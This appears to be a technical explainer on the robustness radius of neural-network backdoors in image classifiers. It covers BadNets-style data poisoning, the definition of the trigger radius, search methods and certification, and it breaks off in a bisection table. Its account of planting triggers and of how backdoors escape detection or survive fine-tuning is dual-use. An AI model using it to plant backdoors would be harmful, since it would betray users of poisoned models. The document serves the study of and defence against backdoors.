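# The robustness radius of a neural network backdoor: definition, measurement and limits

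## What is a backdoor, and in what ways can one be strong?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule, acquired during training or through later tampering, that makes the network give an answer chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger the network behaves normally, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where a trigger might be a sticker on a road sign or a pair of glasses on a face. The robustness radius of a backdoor is the size of the smallest change to the trigger that makes the network stop giving the attacker's answer. It measures one kind of strength, but a backdoor can also be strong in ways that are largely unrelated to its radius.

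### Scores, margins and the decision boundary

An image classifier takes an image and returns a number, called a score or logit, for each label it can assign. It predicts the label with the highest score.

Take a photograph of a dog from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, which run from 0 to 1 in the examples below. To the classifier, then, the photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Say the scores come out at 6 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 1 for "truck", with the other seven labels lower still. The prediction is "dog", with 2 points to spare over the runner-up. That lead is the logit margin. In the notation of *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023),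 where z_y(x) is the score of label y on input x, the margin for label y is

φ_y(x) = z_y(x) − max z_y′(x), with the maximum over all labels y′ other than y.

The classifier predicts y exactly when this quantity is positive. The decision boundary for y is the set of points where the quantity is zero, meaning y ties with another label for the highest score.

The logit margin, a gap between outputs, is different from the distance to the boundary, which is how much the pixels have to change before the label flips. Doubling every score raises the dog's margin from 2 to 4 without changing any prediction or moving the boundary. A confident prediction can therefore be close to the boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) gives "robust radius" as another name for this distance, and the radius of a backdoor is a related quantity.

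### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the method to BadNets, an attack that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017. The attacker picks some training images, stamps a small patch on each and changes every label to the same chosen one.

In the running example, the patch is a white three-by-three-pixel square in the bottom right-hand corner, and the attacker wants the label "truck". The attacker may need to poison only a few images. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) poisoned between 0.1% and 10% of the training set, or 50 to 5,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The network still learns what dogs look like from the many clean images of dogs. But the stamped dogs, frogs and ships share a label and have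 nothing in common except the square, so training lowers the error on them by associating the square with "truck".

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, wrote the stamping as a formula that later papers have largely kept:

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the triggered input, Δ is the pattern, and M is a mask that marks the trigger region. Multiplication is entry by entry. Inside the white square M is 1, so a pixel value of 0.2 becomes 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 = 1. Everywhere else M is 0 and pixel values stay the same. The square covers nine pixels, or 27 of the image's 3,072 numbers. A mask with values between 0 and 1 would blend the pattern into the image, and some attacks use such a mask to spread a faint trigger over the whole image.

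The photograph's true label, "dog", is its source label, and "truck" is the target label. Clean accuracy is the percentage of untouched test images that the finished network labels correctly. Attack success rate is the percentage of triggered inputs that receive the target label, counting only images that do not already show trucks. An attacker wants a high attack success rate, but also high clean accuracy, because a drop in clean accuracy would make the network's buyer suspicious. An ordinary network that Wu and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached a clean accuracy of 93.65%. Wang and colleagues report that BadNets achieved an attack success rate above 99% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with no loss of performance on clean images.

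The same paper describes the effect of the poisoning geometrically. In a clean network, a photograph of a dog may lie far from the region of inputs classified as trucks. The backdoor adds a new "truck" region that an image of any class can reach by a short move, the nine-pixel change that the patch requires. This region has its own decision boundary, and the radius is meant to measure how far behind that boundary a triggered input lies.

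### Measuring the size of a change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to push a particular input across a decision boundary. According to Wang and colleagues, it needs no tampering with the network but fails on other images, whereas a backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images, but only after someone has planted the backdoor. The robustness radius is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, confined to the trigger region, that makes the network change its prediction on a triggered input.

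Which change is smallest depends on how we measure size, and three measures, called norms, are common. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change. Suppose someone dims one pixel of the white square by 0.3 in red and 0.4 in green and leaves blue alone. That change has an L1 size of 0.7, an L2 size of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and an L∞ size of 0.4.

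Suppose the same person instead dims all 27 numbers in the square by 0.1 each. This change has an L1 size of 2.7, an L2 size of about 0.52 and an L∞ size of 0.1. It is almost four times as large as the first change by the L1 norm, about the same size by the L2 norm and a quarter as large by the L∞ norm. A radius therefore means little unless its norm is given, and radii measured in different norms are not directly comparable.

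### What "strong" can mean

In the most familiar sense, a backdoor is strong if its trigger works on most inputs. The attack success rate measures this, but attack papers routinely report rates close to 100%, so it does little to distinguish one backdoor from another. It is also measured with the trigger exactly as the attacker designed it and the network as the attacker left it.

Changing the trigger is one way to break those conditions. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) used a three-by-three square of black and grey pixels as the trigger, much like the running example. It reports one test that moved the square to other positions in the test images and another that changed the shade of its grey pixels. The success rate was sensitive to both changes. *A4O* (2025) describes a related test that weakens a trigger step by step, and the success rate also fell as the trigger grew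 fainter.

Backdoors differ in how much change to the trigger they tolerate, even when the unaltered trigger works equally well. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites two earlier methods as examples. One shrinks the radius around the planted trigger without substantially weakening the backdoor. The other, from *BELT* (2023), keeps the planted trigger effective but makes near copies less likely to work. Two networks could therefore both classify almost every image with the pure white square as "truck", but classify images differently when the square is slightly grey.

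A backdoor can also be strong in the sense that it survives retraining. Many users download a trained network and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own clean data. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested this by fine-tuning backdoored classifiers of German road signs on a smaller set of Belgian signs. The BadNets backdoor faded slowly, while a "handcrafted" backdoor was gone after a single pass through the data. A third backdoor, which the attacker had built into the network's architecture, remained, although the label it forced sometimes changed.

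A backdoor's success rate before retraining is a poor guide to how well it survives retraining, and one can rise while the other falls. When Wu and colleagues applied no defence on CIFAR-10, poisoning a larger share of the training images raised the success rate in most cases. After fine-tuning on a small clean set, the success rate first rose with the share of poisoned images and then fell sharply. They examined the reason for one attack. With 5% of the data poisoned, the network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct. With 10% poisoned, the figure was 92%, and they think fine-tuning then changed the weights much more and so removed the backdoor. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two settings of a single attack.

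Finally, a backdoor can be strong in the sense that it escapes detection. One leading family of detectors uses trigger inversion. Given a suspect network and some clean images, the defender uses optimisation to search, for each label, for a small pattern that makes the network assign that label to many inputs. If one label needs a far smaller pattern than the others, the defender suspects a backdoor that targets it. Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, works this way.

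Even a near-perfect success rate does not determine whether a detector such as Neural Cleanse will catch a backdoor. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in networks of the same design for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a sister collection with a hundred classes. Both backdoors succeeded on more than 99% of triggered inputs. Neural Cleanse gives each label an anomaly index and flags values above 2. The CIFAR-10 network scored 2.36 and the CIFAR-100 network 1.94, so the detector caught only the first backdoor, though neither attack in this comparison used a special evasion strategy. The scores are close, and the difference between the datasets may explain the gap.

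### Where the radius came from

We can measure a backdoor's success rate by counting how often the trigger works, and its survival by retraining the network and counting again. Tolerance of altered triggers is harder to measure because there are endlessly many ways to alter a trigger. The robustness radius is an attempt to express this tolerance as a single number.

The measure comes from *Gradient Shaping* by Zhu, Tang and colleagues, first posted in January 2023 and published at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in early 2024. They wanted to explain why trigger inversion works as well as it does, and concluded that typical backdoors respond to a wide range of variations on their triggers. They found that a backdoor often tolerates more noise on its trigger than the network's ordinary task tolerates on the features it depends on. A defender searching for the trigger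 therefore doesn't need to recover the planted pattern exactly, so the tolerance that keeps a backdoor working when its trigger is distorted may also make it easier to detect.

Zhu and colleagues defined the trigger effective radius to measure how much a triggered input can change before the backdoor stops working. They defined it first for a single input and then as an average over many, and estimated it for ten known attacks on CIFAR-10. Each estimate came from a computer search for a small change that flips the prediction. Because such a search can miss a smaller change, the published values are upper bounds on the true radius and don't guarantee that the backdoor withstands all changes up to that size.

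Chen and colleagues have since restated the definition and used it in their own work on backdoors. *What Response Marginals Miss*, from October 2026, still describes the 2024 result in terms of the planted trigger's effective radius. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) also cover this line of research in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors that began work in 2020. They judge trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds.

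Reese and colleagues, summarizing work by Zhu and colleagues, use "change rate" for how quickly the network's output shifts as a triggered input moves away from the exact trigger. A high change rate goes with a small radius, because a smaller perturbation is enough to reach the decision boundary. Reese and colleagues also use "trigger robustness" for tolerance to small perturbations, and treat it as one of several factors behind detectability. In their analysis, slight variants of a more tolerant trigger still work on more inputs. This tends to widen the statistical distance between the behavior of a backdoored network and that of a clean one, and that distance determines how easily a detector can tell the two apart.

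## How is the trigger radius of a single input defined?

The trigger radius is the robustness radius of a backdoor measured on one triggered input, such as the photograph of a dog with the white square in its corner. Zhu and colleagues drew it in their conference slides as the distance from that input to the decision boundary within a "trigger area subspace", the set of images that differ from it only inside the trigger region.

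### The definition as a minimisation

Zhu and colleagues call this quantity the sample-specific trigger effective radius and set it out in their Definition 1. It builds the triggered input x′ with the Neural Cleanse formula, using a mask M that contains only zeros and ones. The radius is the smallest perturbation ε of the coordinates where M is 1 that gives x′ + ε a different label from x′. We can write this as a minimisation:

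r(x′) = min ‖ε‖, over all ε with ε_i = 0 wherever M_i = 0 and argmax f(x′ + ε) ≠ argmax f(x′)

Here f is the network, argmax f is the label with the highest score, and the double bars stand for size in some norm. The condition on ε_i keeps the change inside the square, and the condition on argmax requires the predicted label to change. We call r(x′) a radius because any smaller change to the square does not change the prediction.

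Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, defined a classifier's robustness at an image as the L2 size of the smallest change, anywhere in the image, that alters the label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, confined the change to a chosen subspace. The trigger radius applies this restricted measure to backdoors, measuring from a triggered input and using the trigger region as the subspace.

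### A linear classifier, solved exactly

No formula gives the minimum for a deep network, but for a linear classifier a few lines of algebra are enough.

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "truck" and "dog", and the trigger is a single white pixel. The margin of "truck" over "dog" is a weighted sum of all the pixel values in the image, plus a constant. On the triggered input the margin is 1.5, and the weights on the trigger pixel's red, green and blue values are 2, 2 and 1. Changing those values by ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ changes the margin by 2ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₃, so the input reaches the decision boundary when this sum equals −1.5.

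In the L2 norm, the weight vector has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a change of size s lowers the margin by at most 3s. The radius is therefore 1.5/3 = 0.5. A change proportional to the weights achieves it, lowering red and green by 1/3 each and blue by 1/6.

The L∞ norm counts only the largest single change, so the most efficient change moves all three values by the same amount t. The margin then falls by (2 + 2 + 1)t = 5t, and the radius is 1.5/5 = 0.3. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so the most efficient change alters only one value with weight 2, and the radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state the general rule, which is to divide the margin by a matching ("dual") norm of the weights. This is the L2 norm for an L2 radius and the L1 norm for an L∞ radius.

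At exactly these distances the two labels tie, so a careful definition needs to say whether a tie counts as a change of label. Fawzi and colleagues count it as one. *DeepFool* instead multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02 to cross the boundary, which would turn a distance of 0.5 into 0.51. The choice of convention hardly affects the number.

### What Definition 1 leaves open

Zhu and colleagues do not specify a norm in Definition 1. L2 is the most likely reading, because the proof in their appendix uses L2 distances, as does the paper they cite for their search method, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). But for the same network and trigger, the radius in the example above is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.75 depending on the norm.

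They also don't require x′ + ε to be a valid image. Szegedy and colleagues keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, and so does *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on measuring the distance to the boundary. This limit doesn't affect the white pixel above, because all its values fall and stay in range. Suppose instead that the trigger pixel is (0.2, 1, 1), with the same weights and margin. The best unrestricted change would lower red by 1/3, making it negative. Under the limit, red can fall by only 0.2, so green and blue have to change more, and the L2 radius rises from 0.5 to about 0.53. A range limit can't lower the radius, because it only removes candidates from the search.

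Definitions also differ in which new labels count. Read literally, Definition 1 allows any label other than the current one, as do Scionis and colleagues. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the new label in advance. To find the any-label radius by their method, a researcher would need to run the search once for each alternative label and keep the smallest result.

The two versions can give different radii. Suppose the linear classifier also has a "cat" label. "Dog" still trails "truck" by 1.5, and the weights that separate them inside the trigger region still have an L2 norm of 3, so the distance to "dog" is 1.5/3 = 0.5. "Cat" trails "truck" by 2, but the corresponding weights have a norm of 5, so the distance to "cat" is 2/5 = 0.4. "Cat" is nearer despite its lower score, so the radius is 0.4 if any new label counts and 0.5 if only the source label does. Counting any new label seems right for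 measuring when the backdoor stops working, because the attacker wanted "truck" and the attack fails if the network outputs "cat". Counting only the source label suits measuring when the network recovers the correct answer.

Definition 1 doesn't suit inputs on which the trigger fails. If the network still answers "dog" when the square is added to an image of a dog, the definition returns a positive number, but that number measures how robust the correct answer is, not how much change the backdoor tolerates. One could record a radius of zero for such an input, or leave it out and report the attack success rate alongside. The choice affects any average over inputs.

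A photograph of a real truck raises a different problem, because the network would label it "truck" even without the square. Perhaps no change inside the square alters the label, in which case the minimisation has no solution and the radius is infinite by convention. *BELT* therefore counts an altered trigger as ineffective only if the clean image does not already receive the target label. Zhu and colleagues restrict their average to images from the source class, which excludes the truck images but not the dog images on which the trigger fails.

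### The region and the whole image

Definition 1 ignores changes outside the square, and in the linear example we can see what difference this makes. Let the weights on all the other numbers in the image have an L2 norm of 4. The full weight vector then has norm √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the change may fall anywhere, the L2 radius is 1.5/5 = 0.3, compared with 0.5 inside the region. (The L∞ radius inside the region is also 0.3, by coincidence.)

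For every network and every norm, restricting the search to the region can raise the radius or leave it the same, but never lower it. Every change inside the region is also a change to the image, so the whole-image search already includes it.

How much the radius rises when changes are restricted to a region depends on how strongly the network relies on that region. Fawzi and colleagues found that for a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional image, the restricted radius is about √(d/m) times the whole-image radius, provided the boundary is not too curved. The white square covers 27 of 3,072 numbers, or 0.9%, so a random subspace of that size would give a factor of roughly 11, although their bounds are loose when m is this small. Poisoned training makes the network rely on the trigger region, so the factor should be lower there than for a random subspace. In the linear example it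 is 5/3, whereas three random directions in a 3,072-dimensional image would give about 32.

The definition restricts changes to the trigger region because a search over the whole image might overturn "truck" by making the dog more dog-like, and the result would then depend on the photograph as much as on the backdoor. The radius therefore does not cover ordinary image damage such as camera noise and compression, which alter every pixel. In the linear example, the trigger survives any change smaller than 0.5 inside the region, but a change of 0.3 spread over the whole image can defeat it.

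### Restoring the original pixels

There is one change inside the region that always removes the trigger, which is to put the original pixels back. Set ε = x − x′. This is zero outside the mask, because x and x′ agree there, and adding it to x′ gives x. If the network does not give the target label to the clean image but does give it to the triggered one, ε meets both conditions of the minimisation. The smallest such change cannot be larger than this one, so

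r(x′) ≤ ‖x′ − x‖

The argument works for any network and any norm. It still holds when pixel values are limited, since x is a real image and so stays within the limits. It also holds if only the source label counts, provided the network classifies the clean image correctly. The radius therefore cannot exceed the amount by which the trigger changes the image, however the network is trained.

For CIFAR-10, *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), a paper on analysing networks through their weights, used an opaque white three-by-three patch for the BadNets attack and the same patch mixed into the image at a weight of 0.2 for the Blended attack. If every pixel value under the patch starts at 0.2, the opaque patch raises each to 1, a change of 0.8. The blended patch raises each to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, a change of 0.16. The table adds a third case, in which white is blended into the whole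 image at the same weight of 0.2.

| Trigger | Numbers changed | Change to each | L2 ceiling | L∞ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque white patch | 27 | 0.80 | 4.16 | 0.80 |
| Same patch, blended at 0.2 | 27 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| White over the whole image, blended at 0.2 | 3,072 | 0.16 | 8.87 | 0.16 |

The blended patch has a fifth of the opaque patch's ceiling in both norms, so its L2 radius on this image cannot exceed 0.83, however thoroughly the network has learned it. The whole-image blend has the same L∞ ceiling as the blended patch, but its L2 ceiling is twice that of the opaque patch because its small changes add up across the image. Whether a trigger is faint therefore depends on the norm, as its radius does.

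Attacks also differ in this respect in practice. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) gave attacks percentile ranks for how much they alter the input, with 0 as the smallest alteration within a dataset. The average rank was 0.15 for BppAttack, which coarsens an image's colours, 0.37 for BadNets, 0.62 for Blend and 0.89 for Narcissus, which optimises its trigger. Percentile ranks don't give distances, but these make it unlikely that the attacks all have the same ceiling.

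Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) encountered the same upper limit in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They define a trigger as a small change to the image and assume that a useful trigger survives small perturbations. They point out that these requirements seem incompatible, because undoing the trigger is itself a small perturbation. They therefore require only that most perturbations up to a given size leave the target label in place. That is a reasonable description of a trigger that works in practice, but it doesn't cover the worst case, which is what the trigger radius measures.

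The clean radius, the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction on the photograph without a trigger, cannot exceed ‖x′ − x‖ either, because adding the trigger is one such change. In fact, the two radii together cannot exceed ‖x′ − x‖. The straight line from the triggered image to the clean one starts with a stretch labelled "truck" and ends with a stretch labelled "dog", and these cannot overlap. The trigger radius is at most the length of the first stretch, and the clean radius is at most the length of the last. Zhu and colleagues report that for BadNets the trigger radius was always much greater than the radius of the network's ordinary task. A conspicuous patch makes ‖x′ − x‖ large enough to allow this, but with a very faint trigger both radii must be small.

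### A fairer comparison

Because of the ceiling, comparing the raw radii of a bold trigger and a faint one partly measures how bold they are. A simple correction, which is a suggestion made here and not an established measure, is to divide by the ceiling:

relative radius = r(x′) / ‖x′ − x‖

The result is the size of the smallest change that defeats the trigger, as a fraction of the size of the change that removes it completely. Both sizes must be in the same norm. The result lies between 0 and 1 on inputs where the trigger works and the clean image does not receive the target label.

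In the earlier example of the linear classifier with two labels, the white trigger pixel might replace a grey one whose three values are all 0.4. The trigger then adds 0.6 to each value, so ‖x′ − x‖ is 0.6 × √3, or about 1.04. It raises the margin by 5 × 0.6 = 3, from −1.5 to 1.5. The radius is 0.5, and dividing it by ‖x′ − x‖ gives a relative radius of about 0.48.

Suppose a fainter trigger adds only 0.12 to each value, and the network has learned weights five times as large: 10, 10 and 5. The margin again rises from −1.5 to 1.5. The weight vector has norm 15, so the radius is 1.5/15 = 0.1, a fifth of the earlier figure. The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is also a fifth of what it was, so the relative radius is still 0.48. The faint backdoor looks much more fragile when measured by the raw radius, although both networks move from "dog" to "truck" by the same margin and both triggers fail after losing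 about the same fraction of their size.

A relative radius near one half is expected when the boundary lies midway between the clean and triggered images. Zhu and colleagues assume this in their appendix proof, where they set the expected distance between the two images to twice the expected radius, but Definition 1 does not require it. A network that gives "truck" a large lead on the triggered image and "dog" only a narrow lead on the clean one could have a relative radius well above one half.

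Existing ways of rescaling a radius serve other purposes, and none removes the advantage of a bold trigger over a faint one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide by ‖x‖, the length of the image as a vector, which adjusts for the photograph's brightness. Zhu and colleagues plot the trigger radius as a multiple of the ordinary task's radius, which compares the backdoor with the rest of the network. *BELT* measures the largest change that leaves the trigger working, rather than the smallest that stops it. It divides this by the largest change that the pixel range permits and adjusts for the number of pixels.

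The relative radius also has drawbacks. If the corner of the photograph is already almost white, the square hardly changes it, and dividing by a number near zero gives an unstable result. The relative radius also discards the absolute size of the raw radius, which is needed to predict whether a trigger survives camera noise, because the size of that noise doesn't depend on the trigger. It makes sense to report both radii.

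### Blended, warped and input-specific triggers

Definition 1 describes a patch that replaces pixels, but many attacks change the image in other ways. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, classifies BadNets as a local trigger that replaces pixels, Blended as a global trigger added to the image, and WaNet as a global trigger that warps the image and varies with the input. Zhu and colleagues measured attacks of all three kinds.

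For a blended trigger, Definition 1 doesn't work if we apply it literally. A typical blended trigger mixes a picture of Hello Kitty into the whole photograph at low opacity. If the weight is 0.2, every entry of the mask M is 0.2. But Definition 1 defines x′ only where M is 0 or 1, and it allows changes only where M is 1, so the trigger region is empty. The obvious fix is to allow changes wherever M is greater than 0, which makes the region the whole image.

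The radius also depends on what the perturbation is added to. Zhu and colleagues add ε to the finished image, while *BELT* adds it to the pattern before blending, so the mask shrinks it. With a blending weight of 0.2, a change of 0.5 to the Hello Kitty picture becomes a change of 0.1 in the photograph. The same alteration therefore counts as five times larger under *BELT*'s convention, and the ceiling rises by the same factor. The two conventions agree for an opaque patch, which has a weight of 1.

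Warping attacks have no separate pattern to perturb. WaNet warps the image slightly, so each pixel takes its value from a nearby point. Zhu and colleagues give each triggered input of such attacks its own mask, and one could define that mask as every pixel whose value has changed. But the mask would then miss some pixels that the warp has moved. In a patch of uniform sky, for example, the warp replaces blue with identical blue, so the mask leaves those pixels out.

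The norms also fit warping triggers poorly. Shifting a sharp edge by half a pixel can greatly change the pixel values along it without any visible effect. Abad and colleagues say that they cannot always name a distance in which the change made by such a trigger is small, but for a blend they can show that no pixel value changes by more than the blending weight. The ceiling ‖x′ − x‖ still applies to a warped image, since one image can always be subtracted from another, but it may not reflect how subtle the warp looks. Measuring tolerance in pixels of displacement would be more natural, but would require a different definition.

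Input-specific triggers do not have to cover the whole image. The survey classifies IAB, which generates a new trigger for each input, as a local attack. The radius of a single input is still well defined if we use that input's own mask and pattern, but it does not describe a shared pattern, because each input has a different trigger, which may cover a region of a different size.

When the region is the whole image, the trigger radius is the distance from the triggered image to the decision boundary. The search may reach that boundary by weakening the trigger or by strengthening the dog's features, and the radius does not show which. Different region sizes also make attacks hard to compare. A BadNets radius covers changes to 27 values, while a WaNet radius may cover changes to nearly all 3,072, and the narrower search favours BadNets. A fair comparison would report the whole-image radius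 for both attacks and add the region radius for the patch.

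## How is the radius computed, and when is the result certified?

To estimate trigger radii, Zhu and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose method for minimising a function of many variables. It chooses each step by using gradients from recent steps to estimate how the function curves. They ran it inside the trigger region on all of CIFAR-10, for networks of two standard designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Each result is an attack upper bound, so the true radius may be smaller. Certifying a radius means proving that no smaller change works, which requires different methods.

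### The search, step by step

The definition of the radius asks for the smallest change that alters the label. An optimiser can't use that condition directly, because the label jumps from one value to another and gives it no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues, whom Zhu and colleagues cite for their method, replaced the condition with a penalty. For a chosen new label l, they minimised

c·‖ε‖ + loss(x′ + ε, l)

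The loss is low when the network favours label l, and the constant c sets the price of a large change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the problem with the squared norm and explains that the search looks for the value of c that gives the smallest successful change. For the white square on the photograph of a dog, such a search would go like this:

1. Choose a new label, such as "dog", and start with the square unaltered.
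2. Choose a value of c. Let L-BFGS minimise the sum over the 27 numbers in the square, with the other 3,045 fixed and every value kept between 0 and 1.
3. Check the label. If c is high, the change stays small and the network may still answer "truck". If c is low, the label flips, but the change is larger than it needs to be.
4. Adjust c, repeat, and keep the smallest change that flipped the label.
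5. Do the same for the other eight labels and keep the smallest result overall.

The main text of Zhu and colleagues' paper doesn't specify the norm, the values of c or the number of starting points, so anyone repeating the measurement has to choose them.

### Why a poor search overstates the radius

Szegedy and colleagues point out that the penalty method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but neural networks generally aren't convex. The search can therefore settle on a change that no small adjustment improves, even when a much smaller change exists elsewhere.

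Suppose only two numbers in the white square matter. Someone dims the first by a and the second by b, and the margin of "truck" over "dog" is

φ(a, b) = 1.6 − 2a − 8·max(0, b − 0.3)

Dimming the first number by a lowers the margin at a constant rate. Dimming the second by b has no effect until b exceeds 0.3, and then lowers the margin four times as fast as dimming the first. The slope in b is zero at the start, so a search that follows the gradient changes only a and stops when it reaches the boundary at a = 0.8. When b exceeds 0.3, the boundary is the line 2a + 8b = 4. The nearest point on it is a ≈ 0.12, b ≈ 0.47, at an L2 distance of 4/√(2² + 8²) ≈ 0.485 from the start, so the search overstates the radius by about 65%.

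Real networks have many such kinks because most use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. Comparing the search result with ‖x′ − x‖, the size of the change that restores the original pixels, catches the worst failures. The radius can't exceed this value, so a search that returns a larger one has missed a smaller change that works.

Even a good search can overestimate the minimum distance. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared a strong penalty-based attack with exact minima on a handwritten-digit network with fewer than 100 hidden units. It used 90 searches, one for each of the nine wrong labels on ten images. In the L∞ norm, the exact method finished on 38 of these. The attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true average was 0.038. The true minimum averaged about 12% smaller per case, but in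 many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller. Random restarts didn't help much. A search that did badly for one new label also tended to do badly for others, so trying every label, as in step 5, may not correct the error.

Those percentages were measured on clean images with changes allowed anywhere, so they don't apply to trigger radii. A search over 27 numbers has less space to cover, but VGG-16 and ResNet-18 are far larger and more complicated networks.

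A search can only overestimate the radius, so small results are more informative than large ones. If a search finds a change of size 0.1 that defeats the trigger, the radius is at most 0.1, and no better search can overturn that. If the smallest change it finds has size 2, the backdoor may be robust or the search may be poor. Zhu and colleagues report that the trigger radius of BadNets was always much greater than the clean radius, which is the radius of the network's ordinary task. The size of the gap makes this plausible, but proving it would take a certified lower bound on the trigger radius and an upper bound on the clean radius, and they have only search results for the trigger.

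### Distances with an error estimate

Some methods also estimate how far their answer might be from the minimum. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, start at the input and follow the gradient in a straight line until they hit the decision boundary, at distance t. They prove that the true L2 distance d satisfies

t/ρ < d ≤ t

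for a chosen ρ greater than √2 and no greater than 2. With ρ = 2 and t = 0.5, the true distance is between 0.25 and 0.5.

The right-hand inequality always holds, because t is the size of a change that reaches the boundary. The left-hand inequality holds only for inputs within a cut-off distance of the boundary, which depends on how sharply the gradient turns. Brau and colleagues say that finding the best cut-off would require knowing all the function's stationary points, and they estimate it from experiments instead. Their proof also assumes a smooth function, which a ReLU network is not, though they argue that a smooth function can stand in for the network. The method could be adapted to a trigger region by following only the gradient inside it. But a confidently classified triggered input may lie too far from the boundary for the estimate to apply, and without a proven cut-off the lower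 figure isn't a certificate.

### A lower bound from steepness

The simplest certificate uses a limit on how fast the margin can fall. The Lipschitz constant L of a function φ over some set of inputs is the smallest number for which

|φ(u) − φ(v)| ≤ L·‖u − v‖

for every pair of inputs u and v in the set. In other words, it is the function's greatest steepness. A change of size s can lower the margin by at most L·s, so the label can't flip until s reaches the margin divided by L:

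r(x′) ≥ φ(x′)/L

When there are several possible new labels, we calculate this ratio for each and take the smallest. For a trigger radius, L only has to cover changes inside the trigger region. This L is never larger than the constant for the whole image, so the guaranteed radius is at least as large. For a linear classifier, L is the dual norm of the weights inside the region, and the bound equals the true radius.

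In the example with two numbers, the steepest slope is √(2² + 8²), or about 8.25, so the certified lower bound is 1.6/8.25 ≈ 0.194. The bound is correct but far below the true radius of 0.485, because the calculation assumes the steepest slope from the start, while the margin doesn't change with b until b exceeds 0.3.

For a deep network, the hard part is finding L. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a valid L, but it is usually so large that the guarantee is almost worthless. CLEVER, a method that Brau and colleagues review, evaluates the gradient at random points near the input. This is more practical, but the random points can miss the steepest place, in which case the "lower bound" may be too high. If every sampled point in our example had b below 0.3, the steepest slope in the sample would be 2, and the calculation would give 1.6/2 = 0.8, well above the true radius.

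A large Lipschitz constant L does not imply a small radius, because a larger L lowers only φ/L, the radius that the formula can guarantee, and may leave the true radius unchanged. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless make this inference. They prove that a modified form of poisoning gives a network a larger local Lipschitz constant, and write that steeper output leads to a smaller trigger radius.

Two networks can have the same radius but different Lipschitz guarantees. Suppose each has a margin of 1.6 and a trigger made of a single number. In the first, the margin falls by 3.2 per unit of change and reaches zero at 0.5. In the second, it stays at 1.6 until the change reaches 0.45, then falls by 32 per unit and also reaches zero at 0.5. Both radii are 0.5, but dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant guarantees 0.5 for the first network and 0.05 for the second. A small guarantee therefore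 doesn't show that the radius is small. That would require a minimum steepness along some path to the boundary, and the Lipschitz constant is a maximum. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a direct relationship between their modification and the radius is hard to derive. Their measurements are better evidence for that relationship, because a search that finds a small change that reaches the boundary proves that the radius is small.

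### Formal verification and bisection

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a given set. Here the statement would be that no change up to size ε inside the white square alters the label "truck". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if it declares only true statements to be true, and complete if it declares all true statements to be true. The proofs of a sound but incomplete verifier are valid, but it may also answer "unknown", in which case we learn nothing about the radius.

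Many incomplete verifiers propagate bounds. They start with the range of each free pixel value and calculate bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is positive, no allowed change can flip the label. The calculated ranges are usually too wide because they include combinations of values that can't occur together, so the method often fails to certify inputs that are robust.

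When this happens, a complete verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into pieces and calculates tighter bounds for each. It might split on whether a particular ReLU's input is positive or negative, or divide the range of one pixel value in half. With k undecided ReLUs, there may be as many as 2^k cases.

A verifier gives a yes-or-no result for one value of ε, so finding the radius takes repeated queries. Carlini and colleagues began with an interval from zero to the distance found by an attack, and halved it repeatedly. A proof at the midpoint raises the lower end, and a counterexample lowers the upper end. In the example with two numbers, we can start with the interval from 0.194, the Lipschitz bound, to 0.8, the search result.

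| Size tested | Answer | The radius lies between |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.194 and 0.800 |
| 0.497 | A change flips the label | 0.194 and 0.497 |
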